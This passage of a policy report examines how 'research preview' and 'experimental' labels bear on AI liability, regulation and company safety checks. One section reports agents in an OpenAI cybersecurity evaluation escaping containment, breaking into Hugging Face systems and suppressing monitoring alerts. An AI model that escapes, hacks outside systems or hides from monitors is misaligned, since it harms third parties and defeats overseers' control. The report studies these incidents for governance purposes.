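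A bare "research preview" label would fail that test because it doesn't identify any characteristic. A general checkbox for the terms would also fail, because the consumer has to accept the shortcoming separately. A provider might satisfy the rule by telling the user that the agent sometimes deletes the wrong files and asking them to accept this before starting. The user's acceptance still wouldn't bar an injury claim under the EU's new product liability rules, which companies can't exclude by contract.

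### Business buyers

Courts are much more willing to enforce these clauses against businesses than against consumers. They assume that a company can read a contract, compare suppliers and insure itself. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every US state has adopted, a clause is presumptively unconscionable if it excludes consequential damages for injuries caused by consumer goods, but not if it excludes them for commercial losses. This rule is for goods, so it may not apply directly to an online agent, but judges take a similar approach to other contracts.

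Courts sometimes refuse to enforce disclaimers against business customers. In *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a farming company had bought tomato-processing equipment that couldn't keep up with its harvest. A California appeals court refused to enforce the manufacturer's disclaimer of warranties and its exclusion of consequential damages. The court considered how little bargaining power the company had and how hard it would have been to predict the machine's failure. The surveying firm could make the same argument, since the provider knew far more about how its agent might fail. But unlike the farming company, which had bought what was supposed to be a working machine, the firm knew the agent was unfinished.

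British law normally requires a supplier's standard exclusions of liability to be reasonable, even between businesses. That test may not help many customers of AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic both choose Irish law for business customers in the UK. EU businesses may have another option under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. Under the Act, a business isn't bound by a term about data that another business imposes on it if the term excludes liability for gross negligence. It is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's deletion of files as a breach of a data obligation the Act covers.

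### Copilot "for entertainment purposes"

A company can disclaim as much for a finished product as for a preview. In its consumer terms, Microsoft described its AI assistant, Copilot, as "for entertainment purposes only" and told people not to rely on it for important advice. Critics objected in 2026 because Microsoft was promoting Copilot as a tool for work. Microsoft reportedly said the phrase was left over from Copilot's origins in the Bing search engine and promised to change it.

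The criticism was fair, although the consumer terms don't govern the versions of Copilot that Microsoft sells to businesses under its Product Terms. Calling Copilot "entertainment" contradicts its obvious purpose, as did OpenAI's statement at ChatGPT's launch that it was "not intended to give advice." A court considering the overall impression would have to weigh one line in the terms against advertisements showing people using Copilot for serious tasks. Volokh's point about calling a chatbot's answers fiction applies too, since few customers would pay to use an entertainment product at work.

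### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would restrict contract terms that waive or unreasonably limit an AI developer's liability. The bill would also treat AI systems as products under federal law and allow people to sue developers for harm. It does not appear to have become law.

The bill's effect on previews would depend largely on what courts considered unreasonable. OpenAI's complete exclusion of liability would be easier to challenge than a cap of 12 months' payments, which is common in business software. But if courts struck down only the exclusion, the cap would still limit the surveying firm to recovering at most $6,000 of its $65,000 loss. If they struck down ordinary caps as well, the bill would also change the price and availability of finished AI services. Providers could reasonably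 object that a $20 subscription can't cover an unlimited loss. That objection is weaker for injuries, where companies already have little power to limit their liability by contract.

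## Laws that treat research and testing differently

A preview clause takes away a customer's rights by contract. Some laws treat experimental products differently regardless of what the parties have agreed. These laws let doctors try drugs that companies can't yet sell, and let pilots fly aircraft that haven't passed full certification. But lawmakers attach conditions to these permissions and rarely excuse experimenters from paying for harm they carelessly cause.

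### Research on people

US federal agencies share a set of regulations on human research called the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". This definition depends on the work's design, so a company can't turn a product launch into research by calling it a research preview.

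A covered study normally needs advance approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants, although some low-risk studies are exempt. Participants usually have to give informed consent. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires the consent form to help people understand why they might or might not want to take part, not just list isolated facts.

Columbia University's *General requirements for informed consent (45 CFR 46.116)*, which reproduces an earlier version of the regulation, requires researchers to tell participants that they can stop at any time without penalty. In studies with more than minimal risk, researchers must also explain whether compensation or medical treatment is available for injuries, but they don't have to provide either. Where relevant, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also requires them to state the approximate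 number of participants and promise to share new findings that might make someone leave.

The rule that matters most for AI companies is that a consent form may not make participants "waive or appear to waive" their legal rights, or release the researchers or their sponsor from liability for negligence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a matching rule for clinical trials of the products it regulates, and the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal rules, still listed it in June 2026.

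In draft guidance from 2011, HHS and the FDA said that the ban covers wording that frees someone, or seems to free them, from responsibility for conduct such as negligence or malpractice. *Exculpatory Language in Informed Consent Documents* (1996), from the federal research office OPRR, had already given examples. A hospital may tell participants that it can't offer compensation for injuries, but it may not ask them to give up their claims.

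OpenAI's clause making use of its service "at your sole risk" would probably break this rule in the consent form for a covered study. People in a regulated experiment therefore keep rights that customers of an ordinary preview often waive.

But the Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, which leaves out most research that private companies fund themselves. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether this affected the emotions they expressed. The journal that published the results in 2014 later expressed concern about consent, but accepted that Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule.

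Maryland, however, applies the federal rules to all human research in the state, regardless of who funds it, and the FDA's rules cover privately funded trials. A company that tested an AI diagnostic tool on patients could therefore be subject to the ban on waivers, while one that offered a general chatbot to the same people probably would not be.

### Unapproved drugs

The clearest US example of experimental status reducing liability is the *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018), which let some seriously ill patients get access to unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission.

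Right to Try laws set strict conditions. According to Triage Cancer's *Right to Try State Laws*, patients must have a life-threatening illness, have run out of approved treatments, give written informed consent and be unable to join a clinical trial. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in people. FDA's *Right to Try* adds that the company must still be developing or producing the drug, and that the drug must not be on clinical hold, an FDA order to stop testing.

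A company that meets these conditions has strong protection from liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* describes the drug's sponsor or manufacturer as having "no liability" for actions under the law. Doctors and others who supply the drug are also protected, unless their conduct is grossly negligent, reckless or deliberately wrongful, so on that reading the manufacturer's protection is wider. It applies only to a drug that the company provided "in compliance with such section", according to the liability note under the statute on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US legal texts. Where the protection doesn't apply, Congress left people's rights to sue under product liability, consumer-protection and warranty law unchanged.

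An AI company would have a weaker case for similar protection, even if it argued that the public benefits from early access to a useful system. Few chatbot users have as good a reason to accept a poorly understood risk as a dying patient with no approved treatment. A chatbot can also harm people who never chose to use it, for example by defaming them, whereas a drug's side effects fall mainly on the person who chose to take it.

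Right to Try is also a poor model for learning from use. Companies must report to the FDA every year, but the agency generally can't count bad outcomes against a drug when deciding whether to approve it later, unless they are critical to judging its safety. Congress justified the law by what patients might gain, whereas AI companies justify research previews by what they expect to learn from them.

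In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would protect an AI developer from some civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used its system at work. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and the main instructions that shape the system's behavior. The bill, which does not appear to have become law, would give no special treatment to a beta or preview.

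### Experimental aircraft

The word "experimental" works most like a release label in aviation. US rules require the operator of an experimental aircraft to display the word near each entrance to the cabin or cockpit and to tell everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental.

The operating rule sets other conditions besides the notice. CustomsMobile has a copy from May 2025, two months before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) amended the rule. Under that version, operators could fly only for the purpose on the aircraft's certificate and couldn't carry people or property for hire. They generally had to fly by day, and needed special permission to fly over a densely populated area. The limits on where the aircraft may fly protect people on the ground, who can't read the word on the door.

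The FAA issues experimental certificates for research and development, but also for market surveys, sales demonstrations and training customers' crews, according to eCFR's *Experimental airworthiness certificates*. A manufacturer can thus openly show an experimental aircraft to possible buyers if it accepts the certificate's limits, which is more honest than having to present a sales effort as research.

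A provisional certificate, which allows limited flights before an aircraft is fully certified, is perhaps the nearest equivalent to a research preview. According to Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, the operator may carry only people who have a proper interest in the flights or whom both the manufacturer and the FAA have authorized. If the manufacturer or the FAA decides that safety requires a change, nobody may fly the aircraft until the manufacturer has made the change and the FAA has approved it.

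An AI company that followed this last rule would have to withdraw a preview once it found a flaw that made the system unsafe, and keep it offline until someone else approved the repair. The aviation rules would not give the company immunity in return. A passenger who knows an aircraft is experimental can still sue a careless pilot, although this knowledge may affect the damages they recover.

### The EU AI Act

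The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't apply to systems or models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service.

A public research preview would struggle to qualify for either exemption. The deciding event, as under the new product liability directive, is the first commercial supply in the EU, even if it is free. Research was hardly ChatGPT's sole purpose, since people also used it to write letters and fix code, even if OpenAI sincerely wanted to learn from them. ChatGPT launched before the Act existed, so the exemptions matter only for later previews.

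The exemption for early testing also excludes tests in real-world conditions, which have their own rules. A company may test certain high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, outside the laboratory before it has met all the usual requirements. Among other conditions, it must:

- get a national authority's approval for a test plan
- finish within six months, which it can extend once by up to six more
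- protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability
- have qualified people oversee the test
- make sure that staff can reverse or disregard the system's decisions

Participants must give informed consent beforehand, except in some police testing. The company must explain the test's purpose, its duration, any likely inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. It must date and document the consent and give each participant a copy. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and either fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test.

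Clicking "Next" would not meet these conditions. The real-world testing rules are also meant for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, not for general chatbots. The developer of an ordinary chatbot can test it privately or release it under the normal rules, but the Act has no separate category for a preview open to everyone.

Companies can also test AI in a regulatory sandbox, a program in which a public authority supervises the work for a limited time. A participant that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined under the Act, but it will "remain liable" under ordinary law for damage that the experiment causes to third parties. Companies that test high-risk systems outside a sandbox are also liable for the damage they cause.

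This division seems sensible. A regulator that has approved an experiment shouldn't fine the company for running it as agreed, but anyone the experiment injures had no part in that agreement. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems and allowing real-world testing of more kinds of product. The proposal left the consent rules and the liability of sandbox participants unchanged.

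### The meaning of "deploy" in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a report on matters such as a new model's intended uses and restrictions before or when they deploy it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. If a preview doesn't count as deployment, developers can delay these disclosures.

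To deploy a model means to make it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The only exception is when this is done "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A public research preview lets members of the public, who are third parties, use the model, so it is deployment unless the exception covers it.

A company could argue that a research preview legally counts as research or testing. OpenAI said it released ChatGPT to learn from users, which sounds like evaluation. If a court looked only at the developer's stated purpose, the label would be useful evidence.

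The exception is better read more narrowly, because developers also learn from users of finished products, and almost any release could qualify if a wish to learn were enough. The word "primary" requires a court to compare purposes, and it could consider whether the company chose the users, gave them tests, charged them or advertised the model for everyday work. An outside laboratory's examination of a model for dangerous abilities fits the exception easily. The release of DALL·E 2 to its first 200 users might have fitted it, but the release of ChatGPT, which a million people came to for answers within five days, would not. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

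SB 53 would not have covered the original ChatGPT anyway. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, around a three-hundredth of California's threshold. ChatGPT ran on an improved version of GPT-3, whose training probably still fell far below the threshold.

The definition also applies to models, but many research previews are features. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, was a new way to use Claude models that were already available to customers in other products. Adding such a feature may create serious new risks, but because the company hasn't deployed a new model, it may not have to issue a new report, regardless of the label it uses.

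The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, defined deployment more broadly. To deploy meant "to use a frontier model or to make a frontier model foreseeably available" to third parties, with exceptions for training, developing and evaluating models and for complying with the law. A company that used an unreleased model in its own business could therefore have counted as deploying it, even if no one else had access.

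Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, who amended it in March 2026 to follow California's law closely. Under both laws, deployment depends on giving a model to a third party, so a public preview raises the same question about its primary purpose. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

Neither definition determines who pays for an injury. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, which reach $1 million per violation for the largest developers. Someone hurt by a model must rely on other laws, which generally don't depend on whether the company had "deployed" it.

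### ChatGPT's launch as an experiment

The table compares the conditions for regulated experiments with the conditions under which OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. No law required OpenAI to meet the conditions for experiments, but they show what the public normally gets in exchange when a law treats an activity as an experiment.

| Condition | US human research | Right to Try | Provisional aircraft | EU real-world tests | ChatGPT's launch |
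|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited numbers | Number set in the study plan | Seriously ill patients without other options | People with a proper interest or authorization | Six months, extendable by six | No waitlist or end date |
| Informed consent | Usually, with no waiver of negligence claims | Written | Notice to each person aboard | Documented, with a right to leave | Three screens of notices |
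| Outside oversight | Review board | Annual reports to the FDA | FAA | National authority | None required |
| Stopping rule | Board can suspend its approval | No access during a clinical hold | No flights until a safety change is approved | Suspend or end the test if a serious problem remains | None announced |
| Care for those harmed | Must explain what is available, if anything | None required; claims restricted | None in the operating rule | Company liable under ordinary law | None announced |

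ChatGPT came closest to meeting research standards on consent, but a review board would probably have asked OpenAI to disclose more than it did on its three screens, including the risks of acting on an answer about health or using the system in a crisis. Users could stop using ChatGPT at any time, but people it made false statements about could not opt out.

OpenAI could fairly object to the comparison. Companies test new websites on the public every day, and most conversations with ChatGPT were no more dangerous than an internet search. The Common Rule treats a risk as minimal if it is no greater than the risks of daily life. Requiring a review board for every software test would cost a great deal and prevent little harm.

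That is a good defense of ChatGPT as an ordinary product launch, but it does not entitle OpenAI to special treatment as a researcher. If ChatGPT was a product, the usual product and advertising rules apply. To get the leniency that some laws give to experiments, OpenAI would have to accept conditions like those in the table.

The lack of a limit on the number of users is the hardest feature to defend as research, although larger trials are better at revealing rare harms. Suppose a hidden flaw seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 200 people, the size of DALL·E 2's first preview, would have only a 0.2% chance of including even one case. A company would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of at least one case, and should expect about ten cases among a million users.

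A company can't find rare dangers without exposing many people, so OpenAI was right that some problems appear only in wide use. But a company that expands in steps and stops after the first serious case may harm one or two people before it finds the flaw, while one that admits a million people in five days may harm ten before anyone has read the first complaint. A stopping rule therefore prevents the most harm when the number of users grows slowly enough for the company to notice the first cases.

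### California v. OpenAI

The conditions also matter for tests that don't involve the public. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in a state court in San Francisco.

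OpenAI was using experimental models for research and hadn't made them available to a third party, so the evaluation was not "deployment" as SB 53 defines it. Bonta relied on older, broader laws. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance rules concern interference with rights that a community or many people share.

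California mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, yet deliberately left out or removed protections while testing the models. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

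Testers sometimes have a good reason to remove a model's safeguards, because they can't measure how well it attacks computers if it refuses to try. But containment then matters more, and California's case is strongest on containment and monitoring. In the state's view, internet users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from "AI companies' unsafe experiments".

California's deception claim alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring but didn't follow its own policies. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A promise of constant monitoring is easier to check against the facts than a general commitment to safety.

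OpenAI's response so far has been brief. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions, and would keep working with Bonta's office. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by withholding details.

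OpenAI's point about the industry has some support. Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that several developers were investigating cases in which their models had acted outside human control. But the fact that a problem is common isn't a defense, and if anything, wide knowledge of the danger makes an escape easier to foresee.

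The nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. That paint was still on the walls, so a court could order the companies to pay for removing it. OpenAI can argue that its attack lasted about two and a half days, affected one platform and is over. California says that similar incidents have come to light since, and that the danger extends to any computer connected to the internet.

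Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own research. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure that agents used inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts, and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that publishes such findings and continues much the same tests has shown that it understood the risk, although OpenAI could reasonably complain that the state would have had less to quote from a company that had studied the problem less.

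The penalties may be small for OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found that both defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. Courts can also count violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far higher. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests its models. An order to change its testing could bring outside oversight to experiments that OpenAI has so far mostly supervised itself.

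## Release labels inside companies' safety checks

AI companies supervise most releases themselves, under safety policies that they write and can change. These policies determine which tests a model goes through before outsiders can use it and what the company publishes about the results. A looser policy for previews could move risk onto users before any court or regulator became involved. In 2025, Google used the "experimental" label to explain a missing safety report, but there is no public evidence that the label allowed a model to be released with a worse test result.

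### The steps before a release

The large developers' policies share many features. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists some of them, such as rules for when to run tests and when to halt development. The table divides a typical release decision into six steps.

| Step | What the company does | How a label could lighten the check |
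|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decides whether its policy covers the release | It might not count a preview as deployment |
| Capability tests | Measures whether the model could, for example, help with a cyberattack | It might run fewer tests or rely on an earlier model's results |
| Thresholds | Compares the results with danger levels it set in advance | It might accept more danger in a temporary release |
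| Safeguards | Adds filters, monitoring or limits on access | It might add fewer for a small release |
| Sign-off | Has senior staff approve the release | It might let a product team approve a preview |
| Publication | Issues a model card or longer report | It might wait for general availability |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the more serious "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must add safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For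 Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit.

A lighter check does the most damage at the first step, because a release outside the policy can skip every later step. A lighter check at the last step gives the public less information, but the model may be just as safe.

Lighter safeguards can be reasonable when few people have access. Suppose one user in a million would use a model to attack a computer network. A preview for 1,000 people has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including such a user, while a release to 300 million people would include about 300. OpenAI considers a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. That makes sense if the company restricts access, but calling a public release a "preview" doesn't reduce the number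 of potential attackers.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, with an "experimental" label and no model card. At first, only paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. Four days later, Google opened it to everyone with a free account, 9to5Google reported.

| Date in 2025 | Version available | Safety information Google published |
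|---|---|---|
| March 25 | "Experimental" model, for subscribers in the Gemini app | None |
| March 29 | The same model, for free users too | None |
| April 16 | The same model, which Google now also called a "preview" | A short model card |
| April 28 | The same model | A 17-page card with results of dangerous-capability tests |
| May 6 | An updated preview | A card covering both versions, three days later |
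| June | General availability | A longer technical report |

On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told a reporter that the model had no safety report because it was an experimental release. According to TIME, she said Google had already run safety tests. She said Google released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them before a production launch, when it would publish a model card.

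By then, Google had already offered the model to its hundreds of millions of free users, writing on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". That is a reasonable commercial aim, but a release that wide is hard to reconcile with the argument that it was too limited to need a safety report.

Google published its first model card on April 16, sooner than Doshi's explanation implied but still 22 days after the release. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (Google, 2025) promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, including one "coming soon", and a detailed technical report after general availability. The dangerous-capability results appeared on April 28. Willison's *gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05* (2025) recorded another preview on June 5, shortly before the general release.

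Google's names for the model make the label even less informative. Google called the March model a "preview" in its April card, then changed the name back to "experimental" in May to distinguish it from the updated version. Readers could not tell from either name how thoroughly Google had tested the model.

### The commitments and Google's reply

Critics said Google had broken promises it made to governments. Nolan and Kahn (2025) quote three sets of voluntary commitments in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

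| Commitment | What Google agreed to do |
|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Publish reports on major public releases more powerful than existing models, which "should include the safety evaluations conducted" |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | "Publicly report" systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | "Provide public transparency on the implementation" of safety evaluations, and explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing risk |

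The Seoul promise on transparency exempted information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but it did not exempt experimental releases. The White House promise applied to public releases, and Nolan and Kahn thought it almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On August 29, about 60 British parliamentarians took up the complaint in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the head of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. They wrote that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timeline for publishing safety reports, and to give the names of each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

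Google rejected the accusation twice. In April, a spokesperson said any suggestion that Google had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). In August, Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

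Google could argue that a report published three weeks or three months late still literally keeps its promise, because the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote don't set a deadline. But the promise is much less useful if people can use a model for weeks before they learn about its risks. The parliamentarians complained about a "minimal" card without mentioning that Google had published an expanded version four months before their letter.

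The company's record on outside testers is harder to defend. In the April 28 card, Google mentioned external testers without naming them, and it had not answered reporters who asked whether governments had tested the model. It finally told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared the model with the British institute only after the March release. The Seoul wording, "if at all", allows a company to leave governments out of its testing but still requires it to disclose whether it did so.

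Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report when the brakes fail. His comparison assumes that Google hadn't tested the model, which the letter didn't establish. Publishing test results late withholds information from the public, but without testing, the company itself may not know about the danger.

### What Google tested, and when

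Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US think tank, saw two possible explanations for the thin April card. Either Google had not finished its safety testing, or it had finished but would hold back the results until a wider release. Google's statements support the second explanation, though not completely.

Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. Development evaluations track a model during and after training. Assurance evaluations are safety tests run by staff outside the development team, who keep the test questions secret from that team. In the May version of its card, Google adds that an internal council reviewed the assurance results and made release decisions.

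The dangerous-capability evaluations in Google's Frontier Safety Framework differ from both kinds of test. They cover four areas, including cyberattacks and weapons that could cause mass casualties. For each area, Google sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. It also sets lower alert thresholds as a safety margin. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled round of tests will stay below the critical level. It therefore tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability, rather than before every release.

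Under this system, Google could release a new model based on an older model's test results. Google says in the card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, but the card doesn't give the dates of those tests. Google's statements therefore show that it did some safety testing before March 25, but not that it had finished the dangerous-capability tests by then.

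On one set of cybersecurity challenges, the March model solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. This crossed an alert threshold but not the critical level. Google responded by planning to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. But the public didn't see the results until a month after free users got access to the model.

For the May preview, Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests and none of the other dangerous-capability tests. The updated model solved 22 of the 48 challenges, compared with 21 for its predecessor, and stayed below the critical level. Google based its decision to run fewer tests on the March model's results, not on the "preview" label. It could use the same reasoning to run fewer tests on an update to a finished product.

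Google also measured both versions against the same critical levels. Nothing in the card suggests that the label led Google to accept a result from an experimental model that it would have refused from a finished one.

### Gemini 2.0 Pro and later previews

The label may have had a more lasting effect on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's safety documents, includes no card for that model. According to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". This fits the practice Doshi described. If a company publishes a card only when a model reaches production, it never has to publish one for a model that stays experimental.

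Google must have tested Gemini 2.0 Pro for dangerous capabilities in at least some areas, since its Gemini 2.5 card compares the newer model's results with the older model's. But people who used Gemini 2.0 Pro had no separate card for that model to consult, and there was no later launch of it at which Google would have published one.

Google seems to have changed its practice since then. Its list dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to November 18, 2025, the day the preview launched. Under the earlier practice, users might never have received a card, because the model never left preview.

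Other companies have delayed or skipped safety reports without relying on a preview label. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, according to TIME, the same delay as for Google's first card. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report. Nolan (2025) notes in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that OpenAI decided not to publish a report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI reasoned that its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. The word "frontier" therefore had a larger documented effect on GPT-4.1, which got no report, than "experimental" had on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose report was delayed.

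### What triggers checks at five companies

The requirements in the companies' written policies depend mostly on a model's abilities and on who can use it. OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to covered models that it has deployed externally and to some internal uses, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI tests these models before deployment and publishes details of its assessments when the models launch. The framework has no separate category for previews, so OpenAI should test and report on a new frontier model even if it calls the public release a research preview. An updated model may get only what OpenAI calls "lighter-touch" evaluations, with or without a preview label.

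Google DeepMind's testing schedule depends less on releases. In September 2025, the company also extended some of its safety reviews for public launches to cover large-scale internal use, because a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous before any customer has access.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It publishes system cards for new models and, every few months, a broader risk report that also considers how the company uses Claude internally. It might not publish a new card for a new feature such as Cowork.

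Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, if Meta judged a model's risk to be high, it would restrict the model to a core research team rather than release it. If it judged the risk to be critical, it would stop development. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set numerical limits for deployment. For example, a model could be deployed only if it answered dishonestly less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie. xAI did not loosen this already lenient limit for betas.

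None of the five companies appears to have adopted a lower danger threshold for previews. OpenAI did put a different exception to its standards in writing. Kahn and Nolan reported in April 2025 that the company would consider releasing a higher-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. That exception may be more useful than a preview label to a company under commercial pressure, because it also applies to finished products.

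The British parliamentarians' definition counts public access as deployment, which would prevent a repeat of Google's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is also simpler than the definitions in California's and New York's laws, which make exceptions for development and evaluation. But it would not cover models that only employees use, or tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running its newer monitoring system on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Safeguards for research models therefore need to start when a model becomes dangerous, even if nobody outside the company can use it.

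### Previews that restrict access

A preview can also be a safety measure. In May 2025, Google announced Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several possible answers before it responds. The company wrote in *Gemini 2.5*, a post about its new models, that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and consult safety experts. It gave Deep Think to selected testers first. Google opened the mode to subscribers on August 1, and its list of model cards gives the same date for Deep Think's card.

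Google had released the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public two months before that announcement, without a model card. The company said it was more cautious with Deep Think, which belongs to the same model family, because of the mode's advanced abilities.

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations for defensive security work, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It published a system card even though most people couldn't use the model. Google, by contrast, offered Gemini 3 Pro widely under the same "preview" label.

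A restricted preview protects the public only as well as the company controls access. A chosen organization can misuse the model or have its login details stolen. A small group of security experts may also not discover how the model would behave with teenagers or people in distress. Even so, the company can find problems while few people are exposed, and withdraw the model without disrupting millions of customers.

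OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This is some evidence for the companies' claim that they need real use to find some problems. It also shows that the first real users can be a company's own staff instead of the public.

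### OpenAI's reviews in 2026

OpenAI tightened its checks after the Hugging Face attack. In August, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, and paused training for about two weeks. It also made its newer monitoring system compulsory when training its most capable models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Constantin reports that the system samples every token (a small unit of text) that a model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing needed.

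On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, its first model to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI could not have avoided these safeguards by calling Astra a research model, because the Critical threshold also applies during development.

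Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make the arguments as rigorous for AI.

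By November, OpenAI had organized its safeguards around three stages, which it described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
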